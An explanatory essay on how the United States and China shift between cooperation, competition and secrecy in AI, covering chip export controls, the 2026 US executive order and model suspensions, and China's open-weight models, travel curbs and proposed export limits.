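# How countries shift between cooperation, competition and secrecy in AI

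## What does it mean for a country to cooperate, compete or keep secrets in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a source of wealth, a military tool and a possible danger, and the countries that develop it have to decide how much of it to let other countries have. They share some things, such as test results and warnings. They may refuse to sell other things to a rival, above all the best computer chips, and they keep some things secret. A country's *posture* on AI is the mix of cooperative, competitive and secretive measures it uses at a given time.

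AI has only recently become a matter for heads of state, and countries competed over it before they pursued diplomacy on it. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 (Scott, *Beyond the Space Race*). AI first appeared on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

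### What there is to share or withhold

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies, most of them American, train these models.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets anyone download the weights and cannot withdraw them afterwards. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months, so countries that build no frontier models of their own still get models that are nearly as good.

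*Compute* means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. A government can deny another country chips more easily than weights, because chips are physical, expensive and come from very few suppliers, while weights can be sent across a border over the internet.

The usual tool is the *export control*, a rule requiring a government licence to send goods, technology or access abroad. The government can grant licences, attach conditions to them or relax the rule, so an export control isn't necessarily a ban. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the American controls on advanced chips are explicitly meant to protect the US lead in AI.

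### The three stances

A *cooperative stance* means sharing knowledge, access, warnings or limits with another country. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, where the parties state common views or pursue common goals in parallel, and collaboration, where they work together. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union coordinated when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which affirmed a shared intent but set up no joint work. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced models, collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. A country gives up much more by letting another country's testers examine a model than by signing a statement, so joint testing is stronger evidence of a cooperative stance.

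An incident hotline is another cooperative measure. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, whereas researchers reserve *superintelligence* for AI far beyond human ability.

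Countries can cooperate without being friends. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the United States could share them because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

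A *competitive stance* means trying to get or stay ahead, either by building faster or by denying a rival what it needs. Countries use subsidies, state credit and lighter regulation to speed up building. One example, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is the one-trillion-yuan investment that the state-owned Bank of China announced. Countries use chip controls to deny rivals hardware.

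A *secretive stance* means withholding models, research, people or information about one's progress. A government can move research into classified facilities or discourage its experts from travelling. For example, the same work cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States because of security concerns. A developer can also finish a model and not release it.

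Denying a rival technology and keeping secrets sometimes overlap. A chip ban is competitive but hides nothing, because the rival knows exactly what it is being denied. Withholding a model also denies the rival a tool, but it hides what the model can do as well, because outsiders cannot run it to test it.

### Why the stances do not lie on one line

A country can move towards cooperation, competition or secrecy in AI without moving away from the other two, so the three stances don't fit on a single scale from openness to secrecy. For example, a government can open a hotline and tighten chip controls in the same month. A single act can also serve two stances. Scott points out that China presents open-source AI as inclusive and cooperative, while models such as DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also help China to shape technical standards and rely less on American technology.

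Most countries therefore hold a mixed posture, and the mix can divide along four lines.

The first is subject, such as safety, trade or military affairs. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while American chip controls on China remained in force. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose building on this kind of division by cooperating in five areas where they think the benefits would be clear and the security risks small: agriculture, education, environmental monitoring, healthcare and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity seems a poor fit, because knowing how to find a weakness in a computer system helps an attacker as much as a defender. Their evidence is also a weak guide to what rivals will do together, because it comes from 714 documents by international organisations: the United Nations, the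 World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. China does not belong to the OECD or NATO.

A country may also cooperate with some countries while competing with others. The United States tests models jointly with Britain and restricts chip sales to China. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, when Chinese commentators expected even tighter American controls.

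A country's posture can also differ by layer of AI: chips, model weights, research papers or people. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 China has also been the main foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Papers therefore move freely between the two countries even though the most advanced chips do not. Chinese companies give model weights away, but the government has told leading AI figures not to travel abroad, so whether China looks open depends on the layer examined.

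The last division is between what a country says and what it does. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has loosened its chip controls several times, for instance by letting the American chip designer Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Countries can also sound more cooperative than they act. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes how the two leaders made a show of friendship on 19 November 2026 amid new friction over chip restrictions.

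### Hiding from whom, and who does the hiding

A country may keep secrets from its rivals, its allies or its own public. It hides its strengths or weaknesses from rivals. It may also hide things from allies, because allies leak or because their companies compete with its own. After the Second World War, the United States cut Britain, one of its closest allies, off from nuclear research that British scientists had worked on. Secrecy towards the public is often unintended. A government can brief an ally in private, but it cannot publish a finding for its own citizens without its rivals reading it too, so it mostly ends up hiding from voters whatever it hides from rivals. Rendall and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of racing, because secrecy makes it harder to hold a serious public debate about the risks.

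Companies and states also keep secrets for different reasons. A company hides its methods mainly to stop other companies, including those in its own country, from copying them, and it may tell its own government very little. A state keeps secrets to protect national security. The two kinds of secrecy look much the same from abroad, so when an AI developer stops sharing its work, a foreign intelligence service may not be able to tell whether the company chose to or its government ordered it to.

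Company and government interests can also conflict, as when a company wants to publish model weights that officials would rather keep in the country. A 2024 report that the US government commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI recommended banning the open release of frontier models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Scott notes that it provoked a fierce argument in the industry.

Governments have to care about these corporate choices because they own so little of the technology. Companies hold the model weights, employ the researchers, run most of the data centres and decide what to publish. Governments rely on these companies even in war. When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, its planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System to select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Späth writes that the system ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic,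 and on software from another company, Palantir.

Governments' dependence on AI companies affects how they cooperate, compete and keep secrets. A government that wants to share a model with foreign testers needs the developer's consent or a law that compels it. Export controls restrain a rival by restricting what the government's own exporters can sell, so those exporters lose sales. Officials can classify a document far more easily than they can stop a company from telling customers and investors how good its product is. States differ in how much influence they have over their companies, so the same corporate decision is stronger evidence of official policy in some countries than in others.

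### The security dilemma

Countries that might all prefer a calmer situation can still end up denying and hiding things. The standard explanation in international relations is the *security dilemma*, in which one country's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observes that within a country, people can put bars on their windows without alarming anybody except burglars. Between states, however, "one state's gain in security often inadvertently threatens others", and no higher authority protects a state that trusts the wrong neighbour.

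Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain depended on trade and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open. Any fleet that strong could also raid coasts, stop other countries' trade and cut off their colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, insisted that the British and German fleets were not alike, because a superior German fleet would make it possible to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The Germans knew that in any quarrel the Royal Navy could threaten their colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

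Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can arm itself defensively without frightening others. The second is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis frames partly in terms of how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack.

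Some invented figures show why the answer matters. Suppose one side spends 100, and each side in turn then needs to spend only half the previous amount to restore its safety. The amounts run 100, 50, 25 and so on, so the build-up dies out and the total never passes 200. If each reply has to be one and a half times the last, the amounts run 100, 150, 225 and keep growing under this rule.

AI scores poorly on the first variable because the same model can help to patch a network or to break into it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Experts disagree about the second variable. Some fear that AI will favour attackers, for example by helping them to invent biological weapons or find an enemy's hidden submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures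 to blunt any attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even if the attacker has superintelligence.

Chip controls fit the pattern reasonably well. Washington can see them as protecting its lead, while Asia Times found a consensus in China that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. But the theory only explains conflict between states that would be content to leave things as they are. If one state really does want to dominate, as Germany did in the 1930s, the other's fear is justified and reassurance will not remove it.

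### Is it a race?

The phrase "AI race" takes a side on exactly this question, which is why people argue about it.

Many statements by American politicians support this view. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites both remarks as evidence of agreement across the parties. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks.

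Späth makes a more analytical case. He argues that the contest between the United States and China is "first-past-the-post", and that frontier models, compute and talent help to decide which of them dominates. Every other country, in his view, is in a different contest, because it can get AI good enough for its needs without building frontier models. The first-past-the-post claim is hard to reconcile with his own rubber-band finding, because coming first should be worth less if followers catch up within months. Coming first would be worth a great deal if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead became decisive, and much of the disagreement over the word is about whether that will happen.

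Critics dispute the picture of a race on several points. Scott sees no finish line, since AI develops continuously and researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports the objection that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that they did not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and that China was not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expresses the same doubt, but two of these three researchers also wrote that paper, so it is hardly independent support.

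The critics have stronger evidence about the United States than about China. Washington allowed the H200 sales, which gave up some of its lead. Beijing's aims are much harder to see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges that China's internal deliberations are closed, so outsiders must infer intent from public messaging and changes to rules. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) questions the word "race". The essay is little evidence of China's aims, because China would have reason to publish it whether or not it was racing.

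Describing AI competition as a race may itself affect how countries behave. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the Americans keep insisting that a race is on. "Competitive stance" is a more modest term. It means that a country is trying to get or stay ahead, and leaves open whether the competition has an end point and whether the rival is also competing.

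## How has the United States' position changed?

Since October 2022, the United States has kept at least some of its best AI chips from China, but most of its other AI policies have changed direction, some more than once. It has tightened, dropped and partly restored its demands on American developers, and in June 2026 it ordered one of them to stop serving foreigners.

### Chips first, then safety tests

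On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, and the machines that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Officials said that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons and to monitor its own population. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader and plainly competitive reason three weeks earlier, when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

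The first version of the export limits required a licence only for chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links on its A100 chip and sold the result in China as the A800. The Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023 to stop this.

In the same month, Biden addressed the risks of AI at home with an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Fifteen companies had already voluntarily promised to test their models, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to a White House (2024) fact sheet. Biden said he aimed to manage AI's risks while keeping America ahead.

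The United States' rules for its own companies led to cooperation abroad. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, which later ran the joint tests with Britain. The United States therefore became more cooperative towards its allies while tightening its chip controls on China.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

Chinese companies could still get round the controls through smugglers and foreign data centres. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department responded with a worldwide rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced a national cap on chip imports. The rule also contained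 the first American export control on model weights, with an exemption for open-weight models.

The policy was meant to keep the largest data centres in the United States and a few allied countries, and to leave smugglers with fewer places to buy. It made the American stance more competitive and strained Washington's relations with the middle group of countries, which it now treated as possible smuggling routes.

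President Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials said the rule would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that the administration had promised a replacement and described possible versions, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and narrower controls on places where smugglers bought chips, such as Southeast Asia. Washington adopted something close to the narrower controls eighteen months later.

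The United States repeatedly changed its policy on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits, and that summer it allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, also for a share of the revenue. Officials argued that Chinese companies that bought American chips would remain dependent on them. By that reasoning, selling chips is as much a competitive measure as withholding them, so it is hard to tell from the sales alone whether the US stance has changed.

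The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to win the "race" in its title by cutting regulation, building data centres faster and selling complete packages of American chips and software to allies. It also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. This combination may explain why, according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy, the large technology companies welcomed the proposed cuts to regulation and some AI safety advocates gave the plan qualified support.

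### April to June 2026: Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. This was only partly secretive, because Anthropic told everyone, including its rivals, roughly what the model could do.

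The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, who began to draft an order on advanced models. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried about American competitiveness, then signed a similar order less than two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days of early access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final version gives it 30.

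The text of the order, signed on 2 June, is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises "new national security considerations". The procedure in the order has several steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, measures a model's hacking ability on a classified benchmark. If the model scores high enough, the agency's director names it a "covered frontier model".
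- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical systems such as power and banking.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may wait longer, although news reports usually described the period as 30 days before release. Before the public release, the government and a few chosen organisations have a tool that other countries lack, so the order made US policy both more competitive and more secretive.

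All of this was voluntary on paper. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models (quoted in Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Two legal commentators criticised the order from opposite sides within a week. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the structure workable but regretted that it was not compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

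### How a rule on nationality became a global shutdown

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails added. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply and cited reports that users could get past the guardrails.

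CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because of how officials had worded the ban. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. American export law has long worked this way. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, the law can treat that as an export to France.

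An online service cannot easily apply such a rule. It may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these reveals citizenship. The French engineer in Texas looks like any other customer there, and a business with a single account may have staff of a dozen nationalities. Blocking foreign countries would have left many foreigners connected. Anthropic had only an hour and a half and would have had to check the citizenship of an enormous number of users, so switching the models off was the only way to be sure of complying. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users' nationality.

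Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It said its staff had seen a demonstration of the method for getting past the guardrails, which revealed only a few minor weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government recalled models for flaws this small, no frontier developer could release anything new. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and officials had offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little to check the company's account against.

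The directive treated allies and rivals alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the ban on "any foreign national" covered British testers as well as Chinese customers. Washington kept the technology from China by denying it to everyone, which hurt its cooperation with allies. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

### The unpublished framework

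OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was about to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company got permission for a broad launch on 8 July.

Officials finished the voluntary framework required by the June order by its deadline of 1 August. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework exempts open models, including the leading Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The forecasting firm Stratfor had warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies sell competing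 models abroad, and this exemption makes that more likely.

Protect Democracy Project, an American non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the two sides agreed on which documents the government would search for. But in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce them.

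The government's letter of 30 October came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny summarised in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). There were 30 records, 60 pages in all, and the framework itself was seven pages long. Officials wrote that releasing such material could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited the confidentiality of business information and of advice to the president.

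Some of this secrecy is ordinary, since a published threshold for hacking ability might help an attacker, or a developer who wanted to stay just below it. It is harder to see why the basic terms of a voluntary scheme must be secret. American allies cannot read them either. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, joint testing with Britain would become much harder.

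### Is it licensing?

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law. He had argued this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank. In his view, officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. His main evidence is the order of events in June. OpenAI accepted a "request" to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, and Conner doubts that OpenAI felt free to refuse. The criticism is not only partisan, since Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also complained of a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks to Fortune (2026).

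The administration's answer is section 3(c) of the June order, which concerns only what "this section" authorises. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic. Conner therefore goes too far in seeing that action as a stark contradiction of the clause. The administration can truthfully call its framework voluntary and still use other powers to pull a model from the market, which should worry developers at least as much as a contradiction would.

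The withheld records partly support Conner. Bot Mutiny found that 28 of the 30 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The names came from the companies' own customer lists, so officials may simply have approved what the companies proposed, but approving customers one by one is still much of what a licensing office does. The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the framework existed.

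There is less evidence on whether a company needs permission to release a model to the public, and it comes from two cases. In one of them, Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court since early in the year over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and Conner suspects that hostility between them played a part. A developer would settle the question if it declined a request like the one made to OpenAI and released its model anyway.

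### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It initially set no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

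Companies face no penalty for missing a date. The accord also does little to change the American stance towards other countries, since it gives no foreign government access to a model or to an auditor's findings. The choice of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to chair the task force is a clearer sign of the American position, because it puts the work under the part of government most used to keeping secrets. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had already argued in Fortune that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

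### The November rule on rented chips

The latest change again concerns chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips they are not allowed to buy. Previously, a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could import Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. Controls on shipping chips to China did not apply because the chips never entered the country. The US government had known about this for years, and Biden's 2023 order had called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that remote access must not become a way round the existing restrictions.

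The rule restricts remote access to computing power by controlling the chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. A Chinese developer therefore can't escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The United States has far more leverage over a data centre owner who will want more American chips next year than over the Chinese customer.

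The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which gives American firms an advantage over companies in friendly countries as well as China.

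For these five countries, the United States has restored part of the policy it abandoned in 2025, but without the national ceilings. The timing was diplomatically awkward because the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi made their show of friendship in Shenzhen.

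## How has China's position changed?

China's government has promoted open-source AI since 2017, and since 2025 Chinese companies have given away many of their best models. In 2026 the government began to restrict what leaves the country. It ordered an American company to undo a takeover, widened its travel limits on AI staff and drafted new export controls. Chinese developers nevertheless kept publishing model weights.

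### From the 2017 plan to the 2023 initiative

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Ministers wanted China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Those aims were competitive, but the plan also called for "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that the phrase then referred broadly to open-source software and to sharing advances between industries, since today's language models did not exist. Chinese leaders still use the phrase, which now also refers to open-weight models.

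In July 2023 Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI, which produces text and images. The rules commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and much of China's later policy is an attempt to achieve both.

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, the same week Washington tightened its chip controls. It holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its political system. It also supports a role for the United Nations in governing AI, and opposes exclusive groups of countries and one-sided measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Poorer countries could read this as an offer of help and Washington as a complaint. The initiative required little of China, because it gave no foreign government access to a Chinese model and set no limit on any Chinese developer.

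### Why Chinese companies give their models away

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025 and published the weights. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it performed nearly as well as the best American model of that kind. Webster writes that R1 showed China was less far behind than foreign observers had assumed, and that it probably surprised many officials in Beijing too.

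According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, Chinese developers hope that giving away their models will win them market share. They can then earn money from these expensive models by selling cloud and support services to businesses that build products on them.

China's chip shortage makes open release more attractive. A developer that runs its model online for millions of users cannot use those chips to train its next model, whereas customers who download the weights run the model on their own chips. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how open release could help them attract investors and staff.

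*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which cheap, open models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and the improvements attract more developers. By March 2026, people had posted more than 100,000 modified versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That figure shows how far Qwen has spread, but not whether Alibaba earns anything from it. By August, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT.

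The diplomatic benefits are harder to measure. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may view China more favorably, and China looks generous partly because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Open models also undercut the high prices those companies charge. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Beijing's support for open weights as a hedge against American bans on exporting compute.

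The open releases began as company decisions, but the government has had to decide whether to allow them. Webster is sure that the government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in recent releases such as DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. China launched the organization at the next conference, in July 2026, and nearly 30 countries joined, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). The Chinese government hopes to use it to cooperate on AI and develop technical standards and rules, mainly with developing countries. At the 2026 conference China also released a plan to promote its open-source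 models abroad and set up international AI cooperation centres.

The organisation has done too little to be judged by its results, but membership may soon have a practical benefit. In October the Chinese commerce ministry said it would make it easier for members to export AI technology to each other when they need it for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 initiative's objection to exclusive groups, because members would get Chinese technology on better terms than other countries would. The plan is still much milder than the American diffusion rule, which set national caps on chip imports.

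### Manus, overseas deals and travel

In April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its founders started it in China but had moved it to Singapore before the sale, so both companies in the deal were based outside China.

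The move to Singapore explains much of Beijing's interest. If founders could develop a product in China, move abroad and sell the company to an American buyer, Chinese export rules would do little to keep the technology in China. Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other relocated start-ups had broken export control law, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

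In early June the government issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. Tan writes that stronger regulations from 1 July gave Beijing wide powers to undo completed deals and block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology. The government also encouraged people to report suspected attempts to get round export controls, for example by sending technology through a third country. Officials had therefore made an example of Meta before they had all these powers.

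The Straits Times also reported that China had extended its travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. The curbs protect knowledge that published weights don't reveal, such as which training methods failed, what the successful ones cost and what a company plans to build next. A foreign competitor could learn all of this by hiring one of the company's engineers. The curbs are probably the most secretive of China's measures in 2026. They also make cooperation on safety harder, because researchers have fewer chances to meet foreign colleagues.

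### The meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai

In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with large technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took part.

Two of the sources said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. Only one said officials had talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under China's national security law, and had raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two said officials were still working out the scope of the limits and might apply them only to future models. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions.

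According to two of the sources, Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking, against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

The talks became more credible on 21 July, when a second report, in the Financial Times, said that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies on tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). But leaders of Chinese AI labs at the Shanghai conference described no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Both accounts can be true if officials were asking for advice and had not yet given instructions. The lab leaders also had a reason to reassure foreign visitors, since customers would hesitate to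 build on models that Beijing might soon withdraw.

In May, Chinese legal experts proposed dividing the restrictions into three levels, according to a summary of their discussion in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay closed to the public or be kept within China.

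### Xi's speech and the argument over it

Xi addressed the Shanghai conference on 17 July, ten days after the Reuters story. He said "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to keep releasing open weights whatever the risk.

Webster disagrees. He points out that Xi offered four views on AI's international development. The first was about openness, and the second called on countries to "ensure security and controllability". Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The pairing has a long history in Chinese politics. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Webster concludes that the government wants both, knows they can conflict and has not yet decided how to balance them.

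He also considers why officials might restrict open models. He thinks they are unlikely to worry much about dissidents using the models against the Communist Party, because Chinese internet users have to prove their identity several times over, the state watches the large platforms, and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason. But American and British government testers had found that the top Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive hacking ability, so officials may have seen no urgent danger yet.

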